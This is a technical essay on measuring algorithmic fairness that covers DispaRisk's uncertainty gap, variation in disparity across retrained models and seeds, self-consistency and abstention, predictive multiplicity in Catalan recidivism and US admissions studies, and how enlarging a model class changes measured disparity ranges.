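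In the worked population, half the people have a positive label, so a predictor that ignores the features has a loss of at least 1 bit per person. The class of all predictors that use only one feature, either u or v, has a V-entropy of 0.934 bits. If predictors can use both features, the V-entropy is 0.861 bits, which is also Shannon's entropy. The features reduce the loss by 0.066 bits for the first class and 0.139 bits for the second. Xu and colleagues call this reduction V-information, or usable information.

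Unlike Shannon's information, usable information can increase through computation alone. Suppose the developer adds a third feature, w = u + v. Anyone who knows u and v can work out w, so Shannon's entropy stays the same. But a one-feature predictor can now give probabilities of 80%, 50% and 20% for w = 2, 1 and 0, and the V-entropy of the one-feature class falls to 0.861 bits.

Xu and colleagues also found that one class of models can be unable to use information about a person's group that another class can use. Some methods try to make data fair by transforming the features until a chosen type of neural network can no longer predict the group from them. On three standard datasets, these methods worked well against the type of network used in training but failed against other types.

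### How DispaRisk computes the gap

Vasquez and colleagues give the example of a lender whose past data predict approvals equally well for urban and rural applicants. Most of the useful information about urban applicants is in the credit score, which a simple model can use, while for rural applicants it is in combinations of features that a simple model misses. A check of the dataset would find nothing wrong, yet a simple model would serve rural applicants worse.

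To detect this, DispaRisk goes through the following steps for each class:

1. Choose a class that represents the models the developer might deploy, such as neural networks of a certain design.
2. Set aside 20% of the data and train one model from the class on the rest. Training minimises cross-entropy, which is the average log loss on the training examples.
3. Compute the log loss of each person in the held-out data. Vasquez and colleagues call this the person's pointwise V-entropy.
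4. Average these losses within each group.
5. Subtract the disadvantaged group's average from the advantaged group's.

A positive result means the model is more uncertain about the advantaged group. Step 4 uses only people with positive labels so that the result is comparable with the equal opportunity gap.

The pointwise measure adapts one that Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) introduced in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*. They compare a model's prediction for an example with the prediction of a second model that doesn't see the features, which shows how much the features help. DispaRisk uses only the uncertainty that remains once the model has seen the features, so it doesn't need the second model.

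A group's average loss under the best model for everyone can differ from the group's own V-entropy, because that model may not be the best one for the group. In the one-feature class, the best predictor for group A alone uses u, and the best predictor for group B alone uses v. Each has a loss of 0.722 bits on its own group, so the two groups are equally easy to predict. A single predictor for both groups can use only one feature, so its predictions are worse for one of them. The uncertainty gap measures this difference in prediction quality, which is not evidence that one group is inherently harder to predict.

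Vasquez and colleagues defend the single model by arguing that losses from different models would not be comparable. Separate models would also make the comparison with equal opportunity uninformative. Among people who all have positive labels, a model that always predicts "positive" with certainty has a loss of zero, so the gap would always be zero.

### From uncertainty to disparity

An uncertainty gap matters because someone will eventually use the probabilities to make decisions. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (Garg, Kim and Reingold, 2019) gives an extreme example. A lender's model predicts repayment perfectly in group A but gives everyone in group B a 50% probability of repaying, and half of group B would repay. If the lender requires a probability of at least 70%, it approves every qualified applicant in A and nobody in B. The uncertainty gap is −1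 bit and the equal opportunity gap is 100 percentage points.

For less extreme cases, Vasquez and colleagues reason that an uncertain model tends to fall back on the more common label. They derive three rules of thumb about how the absolute size of the uncertainty gap relates to disparity:

- A larger uncertainty gap among people with positive labels goes with a larger equal opportunity gap.
- If the positive label is the more common one, a larger uncertainty gap over everyone goes with a larger demographic disparity.
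- If the negative label is the more common one, a larger uncertainty gap over everyone goes with a smaller demographic disparity.

The rule for equal opportunity follows almost directly from the definitions. A person with a positive label has a log loss above 1 bit exactly when the model gives that label a probability below 50%, which is when a cutoff of 50% would wrongly reject them. The average loss among people with positive labels is therefore a graded version of the false negative rate, so the group with the higher loss should usually have the lower true positive rate.

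The two rules for demographic disparity are less reliable because they use the absolute size of the gap, which doesn't show which group is more uncertain. Suppose most labels are negative, and group A has more positive predictions than group B. The disparity shrinks if the model becomes less certain about A and rejects more of its members, but grows if the same happens with B. The third rule covers only the first case.

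The third rule also has a simpler explanation. Suppose that 10% of the men in a dataset and 2% of the women have high incomes, and that there are as many men as women. A model that ignores every feature gives each person a 6% chance of a high income, so its demographic disparity and equal opportunity gap are both zero. Its average log loss is 0.49 bits for men and 0.17 bits for women, an uncertainty gap of 0.32 bits, because it gives high incomes a low probability and more men have them. A better model will usually reduce this gap as it learns who has a high income, and will also predict high incomes for more men than women. A large uncertainty gap with a small demographic disparity can therefore mean only that a model has learned little.

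### Tests on incomes, photographs and tweets

Vasquez and colleagues tested DispaRisk on three datasets, with five model classes for each:

- The census data contain 41 variables on 299,285 Americans from the mid-1990s. The task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and women are the disadvantaged group. The classes are neural networks that differ in their activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input. One class, called linear, has no activation function.
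- FACET is a set of photographs that Meta released for testing the fairness of vision models. Vasquez and colleagues cut out 50,000 images of one person each. The task is to recognise what kind of person the image shows, such as a lawman or a nurse. People whom the annotators did not perceive as masculine are the disadvantaged group. The classes are five well-known designs for vision models.
- The third dataset has 24,802 tweets, and the task is to identify those that contain no harassment. The disadvantaged group is tweets in a predominantly African-American dialect, as estimated by another model. The classes are five language models, including BERT and GPT-2, that the researchers trained further on the tweets.

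They estimated each class's uncertainty gap from one fitted model. They then trained more models from the class, such as networks with different numbers of hidden layers, and averaged their disparities. Each class is one point in their plots, and the table gives the approximate ranges on the axes. All values are absolute.

| Positive label | Uncertainty gap, positive labels only (bits) | Equal opportunity gap (points) | Uncertainty gap, everyone (bits) | Demographic disparity (points) |
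|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | 0.695–0.720 | 13–15 | 0.147–0.165 | 3.5–4.8 |
| No harassment | 0.275–0.450 | 5–9 | 0.18–0.28 | 24.5–26 |
| Lawman | 0.025–0.225 | 2–3.5 | 0.02–0.18 | 6.8–7.4 |
| Nurse | 0.80–1.15 | 6–14 | 0.02–0.18 | 2.6–3.6 |

Vasquez and colleagues report that the trend follows their rules of thumb in all eight comparisons. The classes most prone to equal opportunity gaps were sigmoid networks for income, DeBERTa for tweets and MobileNet for photographs. For demographic disparity, they name GELU and sigmoid networks for income and DeBERTa for tweets. For photographs, they name DenseNet when the label is lawmen and the Vision Transformer when it is nurses.

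Five points are very few for establishing a trend. With so few, a correlation has to exceed 0.88 to pass the usual 5% significance test, and an observed correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.99. Vasquez and colleagues report no correlation coefficients. Eight trends in the predicted direction are better evidence than one, since eight fair coins would all land heads only about once in 256 tries. But the comparisons aren't independent, because they come from only three datasets and use the same fitted models for both metrics.

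An earlier draft from 2024 had even less evidence. It covered four classes per dataset and averaged disparities over two trained models per class. With only four points, a correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to pass the same test. In that draft, Vasquez and colleagues also contradict themselves about the linear and GELU classes in two passages on the income data. The final paper lists GELU among the riskier classes for demographic disparity and draws no conclusion about linear networks. The contradiction is an easy mistake to make when the best and worst classes differ by little more than one percentage point.

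The small differences also make the ranking less useful. On the tweets, all five classes have a demographic disparity of about 25 points, which is also the difference between the groups' rates of positive labels. A developer could get that figure by counting labels, and switching classes would change it by at most 1.5 points. The choice of class matters more for nurses, where the equal opportunity gap ranges from about 6 to 14 points.

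A developer also cannot convert uncertainty gaps, in bits, into equal opportunity gaps, in percentage points, in a way that holds across datasets. The uncertainty gaps among people with positive labels are smaller for income than for nurses, but the equal opportunity gaps are mostly larger. At best, a developer can use the uncertainty gap to rank model classes on the same data.

In the photographs of lawmen, "lawman" is the most common label and is more frequent among people perceived as masculine. The fitted models were more uncertain about everyone else. If uncertain models fall back on the common label, they should predict "lawman" more often for them, which would narrow the disparity. But the rule of thumb predicts a wider disparity, and Vasquez and colleagues say the plot confirms it. If they are right about the plot, the explanation behind the rule must be wrong in this case.

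Vasquez and colleagues compare DispaRisk with statistics of the dataset, which give one value for all five classes and so cannot rank them. DispaRisk already fits a model to measure the uncertainty gap, so they could also have computed that model's equal opportunity gap directly and compared the two. Without that comparison, the experiments don't establish whether the uncertainty gap predicts the disparities of later models any better than this simpler number.

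An earlier version of DispaRisk used a different measure, the usable information that the features contain about a person's group. This is close to the balanced error rate test, since both ask how well a class can guess the group. For each class, Vasquez and colleagues compared this information with the demographic disparity of the best-performing quarter of their models. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair and the groups were men and women:

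| Class | Information about gender (nats) | Demographic disparity (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.222 | 10.3 | 89.9% |
| One hidden layer | 0.358 | 14.8 | 93.4% |
| Two hidden layers | 0.360 | 15.6 | 93.6% |
| Three hidden layers | 0.367 | 15.3 | 93.6% |
| AlexNet | 0.606 | 18.6 | 95.9% |
| ResNet18 | 0.620 | 19.1 | 96.0% |

A nat is about 1.44 bits. The two middle columns rank the classes almost identically, so this is a clearer pattern than five closely spaced points. On four other datasets, the linear class also had the least information about the group and the lowest disparity, but the three deeper classes were too similar to rank reliably. The linear class was also the least accurate on all four, as it was on CelebA, so the measure partly reflects how much each class can learn in general.

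### The case for using it, and its costs

The main advantage of DispaRisk is that developers can use it early. Vasquez and colleagues want them to find likely disparities before they settle on a model, when the data or the model class is still easy to change. DispaRisk falls between a dataset check and a single-model metric, and it measures every class in bits, so a developer can compare a linear network with a sigmoid one.

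The uncertainty gap can also be estimated for images and text. Mutual information, a standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, is hard to estimate when each example has thousands of dimensions. Xu and colleagues showed that limiting the class of models makes the estimate manageable. They proved a bound on the estimate's error that shrinks with more data and grows with the complexity of the class.

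"Early" still means training at least one model per class, which takes far longer than counting labels. To save time, Vasquez and colleagues suggest testing one representative of each group of similar designs, or stopping unpromising training runs early. They also advise developers to choose classes that match what they expect to deploy. They think too narrow a class can miss important biases, while too broad a class can weaken the signal.

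DispaRisk can also suggest which features matter to the model. It hides each feature from the fitted model and measures how much the average log loss rises. On the census data, hiding education or capital gains raised the loss most for men under the sigmoid model. On the tweets, racial and homophobic slurs had the largest effect, and in the photographs the background mattered more than the person.

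Vasquez and colleagues interpret these features as drivers of the disparity, but they measured the effect in only one group for each dataset. The census result shows that the model relies on education when it predicts men's incomes. If it relies on education just as much for women, education may contribute nothing to the gap. The model was also never trained on data with the feature hidden, so some of the extra loss may come from unfamiliar inputs. A model trained without the education feature might recover much of the same information from occupation.

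Vasquez and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof of their rules of thumb and that their measure adapts existing measures. They give no guarantee on how far off a disparity predicted this way could be, and leave that to future work.

### One fitted model, or the whole class

The boldest claim for DispaRisk is that it measures "an entire model family", whereas a single-model metric measures one member. This is fair for V-entropy itself, because a V-entropy of 0.934 bits means that every predictor in the class has an expected loss of at least 0.934 bits.

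The uncertainty gap has no such property. The infimum applies to the loss over everyone, and the gap is then just a feature of whichever model achieves it. Other members of the class can have larger gaps, smaller gaps or gaps in the other direction. The definition also assumes that the class has one best model, or at least that all its best models have the same gap. The worked population shows that they may not:

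| Predictor | Log loss, A (bits) | Log loss, B (bits) | Log loss, everyone (bits) | Uncertainty gap, A − B (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best using only u | 0.800 | 1.068 | 0.934 | −0.268 |
| Best using only v | 1.068 | 0.800 | 0.934 | +0.268 |
| Best using both | 0.861 | 0.861 | 0.861 | 0 |

The best predictor that uses only u gives a probability of 65% when u = 1 and 35% when u = 0. The label matches u for 80% of group A and 50% of group B, which produces the losses in the first row. The best predictor that uses only v gives the same probabilities based on v, but the two groups' losses are swapped. Both predictors achieve the V-entropy of the one-feature class, but their uncertainty gaps have opposite signs. An auditor who fits one model would find one of these gaps and have no indication that the other exists.

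Taking the absolute value, as Vasquez and colleagues do in their plots, would give 0.268 bits either way. The answer is then unique in this symmetrical example, but it no longer shows which group the model serves worse. In a less symmetrical population, two best models could have gaps that differ in size as well as in sign.

Allowing both features removes the tie. The best predictor then gives probabilities of 80%, 50%, 50% and 20% in the four rows of the population table. Any other set of probabilities has a higher expected loss, so the uncertainty gap is unambiguously zero. But a lender has to turn these probabilities into decisions. Half the population has a probability of exactly 50%, so "predict u" and "predict v" remain equally accurate decision rules, with equal opportunity gaps of +30 and −30 points. The uncertainty gap does not reflect either of these gaps because it describes the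 probabilities, not the decisions.

A real training run also stops short of the best model. In DispaRisk's experiments, training makes five passes over the data, with adjustments if the model overfits. The fitted model's expected loss can't be lower than the V-entropy, so apart from sampling error in the finite held-out data, the loss can only be too high. The gap can be too high or too low, and its error can be much larger than the error in the loss.

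Suppose training on both features produces a model that leans slightly towards u, giving probabilities of 60% and 40% in the two middle rows instead of 50%. Its loss is 0.876 bits, only 1.7% above the minimum. But its loss is 0.788 bits on group A and 0.963 bits on group B, so its uncertainty gap is −0.175 bits. With probabilities of 55% and 45%, the loss is 0.4% above the minimum and the gap is still −0.087 bits. Halving the lean halves the gap but cuts the excess loss to about a quarter, so a loss close to the minimum doesn't guarantee that the gap is close to its value at the minimum.

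The invented population exaggerates this effect, because its groups need opposite features. Still, the five classes in the census experiment differed by less than 0.02 bits in their uncertainty gaps over everyone, and each estimate came from one fitted model. Stopping training slightly earlier or later could have changed their order. Fitting each class several times would show how much the gap varies, but it would multiply the computation, and the measure is appealing because it needs only one model.

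## The spread of disparity when a model is retrained

Running one training procedure many times produces a family of models. The developer keeps the code and the model class fixed, while the random seed, the order of the training examples or the sample of people in the data varies by chance. Each run yields one model and one disparity. This approach counts each model in proportion to how often training produces it, unlike the searches for the smallest and largest disparity.

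### Rerunning the code and resampling the data

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. In a neural network, it usually determines the starting weights and the order in which training uses the examples. To measure seed variation, a researcher trains several models on the same data with different seeds and scores them all on the same test set. The spread of the scores shows how much a developer's result could change if they retrained the model with a new seed.

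Some procedures have almost no seed variation. A logistic regression usually has a single best fit, and a good solver finds it from any starting point. But the fit would have been different if other people had been in the data. The bootstrap estimates this second kind of variation. The researcher draws new training sets from the original one at random, with replacement, and trains a model on each. In each new set, some people appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), Cooper, Lee and colleagues typically drew 101 training sets this way, and repeated this for ten divisions of the data into training and test sets.

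"Bootstrap" can also mean resampling the test set, which gives a confidence interval for the disparity of a single trained model. That interval accounts for chance in who was included in the test set, but the disparity of a retrained model could still fall far outside it.

Some experiments vary the training data and the test data together. In *Debiasing classifiers*, Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues (2020) tested three methods for reducing disparity on nine datasets, dividing each into training and test data 100 times. Fairness on the test data varied widely in nearly all the experiments, and the methods sometimes made it worse. Because each division changed both sets of data, we can't tell how much of the variation came from each.

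### Signed and absolute averages

If training in the worked population is equally likely to produce "predict u" and "predict v", their 30-point gaps average to zero. The table gives the equal opportunity gap, in percentage points, for this procedure and three others.

| Rules that training produces | Average gap | Average absolute gap | Standard deviation | 10th to 90th percentile | Runs with a gap over 10 points |
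|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "u and v" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0 | 0% |
| "Predict u" 50%, "predict v" 50% | 0 | 30 | 30 | −30 to +30 | 100% |
| "Predict u" 80%, "predict v" 20% | +18 | 30 | 24 | −30 to +30 | 100% |
| "u and v" 90%, "predict u" 5%, "predict v" 5% | 0 | 3 | 9.5 | 0 to 0 | 10% |

The signed average matters if a vendor trains a separate model for each of a hundred banks. A bank that trains one model and uses it for years needs the average absolute gap or, better, the share of runs in which the gap exceeds the bank's limit. In the last row, the percentiles don't reflect the large gaps because those gaps occur in only one run in ten.

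Rare large gaps also take many runs to find. If one run in ten exceeds the limit, a researcher who trains five models has a 59% chance of seeing no such run. It takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

Noise in the test set, however, inflates the absolute average. Suppose a model approves 65% of qualified people in both groups, and the test set contains 50 qualified people from each. The measured gap then has a standard error of 9.5 percentage points, so its absolute value averages about 7.6 points even though the true gap is zero. Reporting the signed average, the standard deviation and the size of the test set alongside the absolute average lets readers notice this inflation.

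### Seeds and data order in neural networks

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, separated two effects of the seed. They trained a small neural network 50 times in each of several settings, mainly to predict income from US census data. They measured bias by average odds, the average of the absolute gaps between men and women in true positive and false positive rates. Average odds varied widely between runs, while overall performance varied much less.

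Most of the variation disappeared when they fixed the order of the examples and varied only the starting weights, but it was as large as before when they fixed the starting weights and varied the order. During training, average odds rose and fell together in runs that saw the examples in the same order, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.04 for runs that shared only their starting weights. Two other tasks gave similar results.

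The order of the training examples matters because the most recent ones strongly influence the model. Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 checkpoints (saved copies of a model from partway through training) and trained them all further on the same sequence of examples. The checkpoints' average odds soon converged. Predictions also changed most often for the smallest category, women with high incomes, so the gap between men and women changed even when overall accuracy didn't.

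This suggests a way to estimate the spread from a single training run. Each epoch, or pass through the data, uses a new random order, so the last 200 epochs of one run should resemble the final epochs of 200 separate runs. In the income task, the cumulative distributions of average odds across epochs and across runs differed by at most 0.07. A developer could therefore measure the spread with a fiftieth of the computation needed for 50 runs. But the main experiments used a network with one hidden layer of 64 units, trained for 300 epochs. Large language models are usually trained on most of their data only once or a few times, so they have no comparable series of epochs to sample.

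Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found a similar effect in a much larger model. They adapted a speech recognition system with two billion parameters to 460 hours of recorded speech, using six seeds. The six models' word error rates differed by only 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings of the same kind, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a more varied collection of recordings.

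The spread was also wide within groups. For Black speakers, whom the system served worst, the six models' error rates spanned 4.68 points, while the 95% interval from resampling the test recordings for one model was 1.76 points wide. This comparison probably understates the effect of the seed, because six draws from a bell curve typically span about 2.5 standard deviations and a 95% interval spans 3.9.

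Ginjala and colleagues compared the effects of the seed and one design choice, how strongly the system compresses the audio. In a grid of three seeds and three compression levels, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression for 8.3%. For gender and age, compression accounted for about 90%. With 960 hours of more varied speech, the seed outweighed compression in only 6 of 30 comparisons, down from 23. They calculate that, with 460 hours, the ethnicity gaps of two systems trained once each, measured relative to the overall error rate, must differ by more than 0.30 to exceed what the seed alone could produce.

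That threshold is rough. If the runs follow a bell curve, a standard deviation estimated from six runs has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate. Ginjala and colleagues say their recommended numbers of seeds are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

Running one finished model on different hardware usually changes its results much less than retraining does. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, kept a language model's weights fixed and varied only the precision of the arithmetic. A common faster setting changed 41 of 204,204 decisions on one graphics processor and 39 on another. It changed none of the audit verdicts under the planned tests. Coarser number formats had larger effects. With one of them, a second model selected 54% of people instead of 45%, and its demographic disparity fell from 5.7 to 4.2 points, below the audit's limit of 5.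 The original result was close enough to the limit that sampling error alone could have put it on either side.

### Repeated pretraining of language models

Few researchers can afford to train a large language model from scratch more than once. Ganesh and colleagues describe an early exception, in which Sellam and colleagues trained 25 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seed. Fairness varied so significantly among the copies that Sellam and colleagues questioned the value of common methods for reducing bias.

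*PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to Pythia, a family of open language models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes. It reports that language modelling is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. Stable general performance does not rule out differences in bias, because the speech experiment shows that models can match on a standard test and still differ in how they treat groups.

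*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) studies bias directly in the ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters. The models share an architecture, training text and settings. The seed changes both the starting weights and the data order, so the comparison can't separate those two effects, which Ganesh and colleagues did. The study also compares 25 models trained on different mixtures of text, with one seed for each mixture. Some of the difference between any two mixtures could therefore be seed variation. The Pythia runs give only a rough idea of how much, because they come from a different and smaller model.

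### Self-consistency

Predictions for individuals can vary between retrained models even when the disparity is stable. Cooper and colleagues trained 100 logistic regressions on resampled COMPAS data and compared their predictions for two people. All 100 models predicted that the first person would reoffend, but they split about evenly on the second, whose prediction would therefore depend on which model a court used.

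They measure this with self-consistency, the probability that two models from the same training procedure agree about a person. If B models include B₀ that predict "negative" and B₁ that predict "positive", the estimate is

1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

Self-consistency equals 1 when all the models agree and is about 0.5 when they split evenly. With 101 models, a split of 82 to 19 gives 0.69. The formula doesn't use the person's actual label, so a procedure can be perfectly self-consistent and always wrong.

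Cooper and colleagues trained several million models of five types, including random forests and small neural networks. Their data included COMPAS, the Adult income data, German and Taiwanese credit records, newer census data and two large sets of US mortgage applications. For random forests on COMPAS, about half the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7, and almost a quarter were at about 0.5. These proportions were nearly identical for white and non-white defendants. In the Adult data, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9, but predictions were less consistent for men than for women.

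In the worked population, if training is equally likely to produce "predict u" and "predict v", self-consistency is 1 for the 100 people whose features match and 0.5 for the other 100. A majority vote among 101 models doesn't help the second group, because one of the rules will have at least 51 votes and the vote will reproduce that rule, including its 30-point gap.

### What abstaining does to measured unfairness

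For this reason, Cooper and colleagues let the ensemble abstain. It gives the majority prediction only for people whose self-consistency is at least 0.75, which requires about 85% of the models to agree. It leaves everyone else to some other process. In a variant that abstains less often, each vote is the majority vote of many models. The table shows the gaps in error rates, in percentage points, for three of their experiments. The figures for the ensembles cover only the people they made a prediction for.

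| Data and model | Gap | Average of single models | Ensemble | Ensemble of ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income, random forests | False negative rate, men and women | 6.3 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| New York mortgages, random forests | False negative rate, Hispanic and other applicants | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | False positive rate, white and non-white defendants | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

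Cooper and colleagues conclude that most standard fairness datasets are "close-to-fair" once researchers account for arbitrariness, with Adult as one of two exceptions. They argue that earlier researchers, who often trained only a handful of models, may have mistaken variance for unfairness.

The table supports a narrower conclusion, because the gap for mortgages and COMPAS was already small before any ensembling, and the first type of ensemble slightly increased it. The baseline is small because it is the difference between the two groups' error rates averaged across models, which lets gaps in opposite directions cancel. Cooper and colleagues report that their individual models had "radically different" error rates for the groups, and they acknowledge that no single model necessarily attains the baseline. Their results are good evidence that these procedures don't consistently favour one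 group by much, but a developer who deploys one model may still get a large gap.

Abstention also removes the hardest cases from the measurement. In the worked population, the ensemble would abstain on the 100 people whose features differ. Among the rest, its accuracy and true positive rate are 80% in both groups, so both gaps are zero. But the whole accuracy gap of "predict u" came from those 100 people, for whom the rule is right for 40 of 50 As and 10 of 50 Bs, so the disparity now depends on how someone else decides their cases.

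With random forests on COMPAS, the ensemble would abstain for almost half the defendants. Cooper and colleagues argue that a model would often have been wrong about these people anyway. In the Adult data, the error rate was close to 40% among people on whom the first type of ensemble abstained and 8% among the others.

Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, try to make good models agree instead. They find pairs of models that disagree, check which one does worse on validation data where they disagree, and correct its predictions there. They also correct predictions that are consistently too high or too low for similar people, and labels that no good model can predict. Together these steps substantially reduced disagreement with little loss of accuracy. Models that agree can still leave a case undecided, however, because they may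 all predict a probability of 50%.

### Reoffending in Catalonia

Prisons in Catalonia have used the risk assessment tool RisCanvi since 2009. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied possible replacements using records of 17,542 releases. They built scoring systems from 43 features and required that a worse value on a feature never lower a person's risk score. For each of ten seeds, they then searched for similarly accurate systems with smaller gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. They tested the resulting 78 models on the 1,881 people released in 2019.

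Two models drawn at random from the 78 agreed about a person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed for almost 70% of people. They agreed this often even though they weighted the features quite differently. Singh and Castillo also proved a lower limit on how much a set of models can agree, given their average error rate. For 78 models that are each wrong 35% of the time, the limit is about 54%. The actual models agreed far more because they tended to make the same mistakes. They disagreed mostly about people close to the cutoff.

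These figures aren't directly comparable with the much worse ones for COMPAS. Cooper and colleagues resampled the training data, whereas Singh and Castillo used the same data throughout and searched for models with small disparities. Their 91% therefore doesn't show how much predictions would change if the prison service retrained its model on another sample of prisoners.

To settle disagreements between models, Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest score any model assigns. They base this on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. The table gives the results for people released in 2019, in percent and percentage points. A false positive is someone the model wrongly predicts will reoffend.

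| Model | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate | Largest gap in false positive rates | Largest gap in false negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 71.5 | 5.2 | 84.3 | 7.5 | 15.0 |
| Scoring system before the fairness search | 64.6 | 43.0 | 17.0 | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| Lowest score from the 78 models | 71.2 | 27.8 | 31.1 | 0.5 | 5.9 |

The policy is 6.6 points more accurate than a single scoring system, but partly because 71% of the people in the test did not reoffend, so predicting "low risk" more often is usually right. Balanced accuracy, which weights reoffenders and non-reoffenders equally, rises by only 0.6 points. The policy also misses 31% of reoffenders, compared with 17% for the single scoring system. Whether that is acceptable depends on how a society weighs longer imprisonment against further crimes.

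### When fairness methods make predictions less consistent

Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, found that models often agree less under a fairness requirement, even though the requirement excludes some models. They trained ten models with different seeds and applied several standard methods for equalising error rates between groups. In one task, predicting students' performance, the original models mostly agreed. After applying one of the methods, they found that the models still agreed on about half the students but split almost evenly on 20%.

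A second experiment used Brazilian college entrance exam data. The methods reduced the average gap in error rates from 28 to 4 points, and accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. With two of the methods, however, the scores of the less consistent half of the students varied much more between seeds than before. This side effect depends on the method, since a third method produced models that agreed on 90% of students.

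This can happen in the worked population if group A is made slightly larger than group B. "Predict u" then makes the fewest errors, so a procedure that minimises errors will choose it every time. If the equal opportunity gap must also be zero, "predict u" no longer qualifies, and the rules "u and v" and "u or v" tie for the fewest errors among those that do. These two rules give opposite predictions to everyone whose u and v differ, so a tie-break now decides the outcome for about half the population.

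Other studies support this. Agrawal and colleagues argued in 2020 that imposing a fairness constraint increases variance. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) adjusted the cutoffs of models trained on photographs of faces to make accuracy more equal between racial groups, and predictions became less consistent for every group. *When mitigating bias is unfair* (2023) argues that models with the same accuracy and group fairness can behave differently, which makes the choice among them arbitrary.

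Singh and Castillo suggest the opposite for their own models, which may agree closely in part because of the extra requirements on fairness and on how features affect the score. They did not compare these models with a similar set that lacked the requirements, so their results don't contradict those of Long and colleagues. Both effects are possible, since a requirement can exclude the models that disagree or exclude the one model that training would otherwise have chosen every time.

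Long and colleagues also propose a remedy: averaging the scores of several corrected models. Averaging 30 models in the Brazilian data and 17 in data on US high school students made the scores as consistent as those of the original models, while the gap in error rates stayed small. *Systemizing Multiplicity* cites this kind of result as evidence that fairness doesn't have to increase multiplicity. However, an average of models that each meet a fairness requirement can still fail to meet it.

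### Swapping models in college admissions

Unstable scores matter less if the people who use them don't follow them closely. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this at a selective US university during the 2022 admissions cycle. They trained two models to predict admission, one on the previous year's applicants and the other on the previous two years'. The models were about equally accurate. For each of 19,545 applications, they randomly chose which model's score, from 1 to 10, admissions officers would see.

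The two models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. Among these, showing the higher of the two scores raised an applicant's chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (standard error 0.33, p = 0.21). The estimated effect didn't grow consistently as the gap between the scores widened. Lee and colleagues also found no clear effect for first-generation students or underrepresented minorities.

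The paper concludes that the officers' decisions were largely insensitive to the choice of model. The experiment rules out effects much larger than one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so the estimated effect of 0.42 percentage points is about a tenth of the admission rate. The 95% confidence interval includes an increase in that rate of about a quarter, which would matter to applicants.

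The experiment also doesn't show why the effect was small. The officers may have given the scores little weight, or relied on them but discounted small differences. Applicants with higher scores got in more often, but that would happen even if nobody looked at the scores, since the models predict the university's past decisions.

The university used the scores only as a rough guide for officers who also read essays and recommendation letters, and no score led to automatic admission or rejection. If a lender instead approves everyone above a cutoff, every prediction that changes between training runs changes a decision.

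## How the choice of model class changes the measurement

Retraining produces new models from the same model class. A developer can also change the class itself by adding a feature, allowing deeper decision trees or switching from logistic regression to a neural network. Each change alters the set of models that a family-level measure covers. Some of the consequences follow from arithmetic alone and hold for any data.

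### Enlarging the class

A class is nested in a larger one if the larger class contains every rule in the smaller one. For example, the class of rules that use one feature is nested in the class of rules that may use two, because a rule in the larger class can ignore one of its features.

Suppose a researcher searches two model classes, one contained in the other, for the smallest and largest disparity under the same limit on loss. Every model in the smaller class that meets the limit is also in the larger class, so the larger class's maximum disparity can't be lower and its minimum can't be higher. The range of disparities therefore widens or stays the same.

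Many researchers instead set the limit relative to the best model in the class, such as "within five points of its accuracy". If a larger class contains a better model, the limit tightens, some models no longer meet it, and the range can shrink.

The worked population illustrates both cases. The table gives equal opportunity gaps in percentage points.

| A rule may use | Best accuracy | Gaps, rules at least 65% accurate | Gaps, rules within 5 points of the best |
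|---|---|---|---|
| u or v, not both | 65% | −30, +30 | −30, +30 |
| u and v | 65% | −30, 0, +30 | −30, 0, +30 |
| u, v and the person's group | 80% | from −80 to +80 | 0 |

A developer limited to one feature can't avoid a 30-point gap at this accuracy. Allowing both features adds the models "u and v" and "u or v", which are equally accurate and have no gap. The ends of the range stay the same, but the smallest absolute gap falls from 30 points to zero.

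A rule that also uses group membership can apply "predict u" to group A and "predict v" to group B. It is right for 80% of each group and has no gap. No other rule in this class is more than 72.5% accurate, so the relative limit excludes them all. The fixed limit still admits "predict u", with its 30-point gap, and some rules with much larger gaps. One of these applies "predict u" to group A and rejects everyone in group B. It is right for 80% of group A and 50% of group B, or 65% overall, but its true positive rates are 80% and zero, a gap of 80 points.

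A researcher could therefore correctly report either a gap of zero or a range of 160 points for the same class and the same people. The fixed limit describes what a lender could do while staying as accurate as it is now, and the relative limit describes what it could do if it required nearly the best accuracy available.

Nesting also provides a check on searches. If a search with a fixed limit finds a narrower range in the larger class than in the smaller one, it must have missed some models in the larger class.

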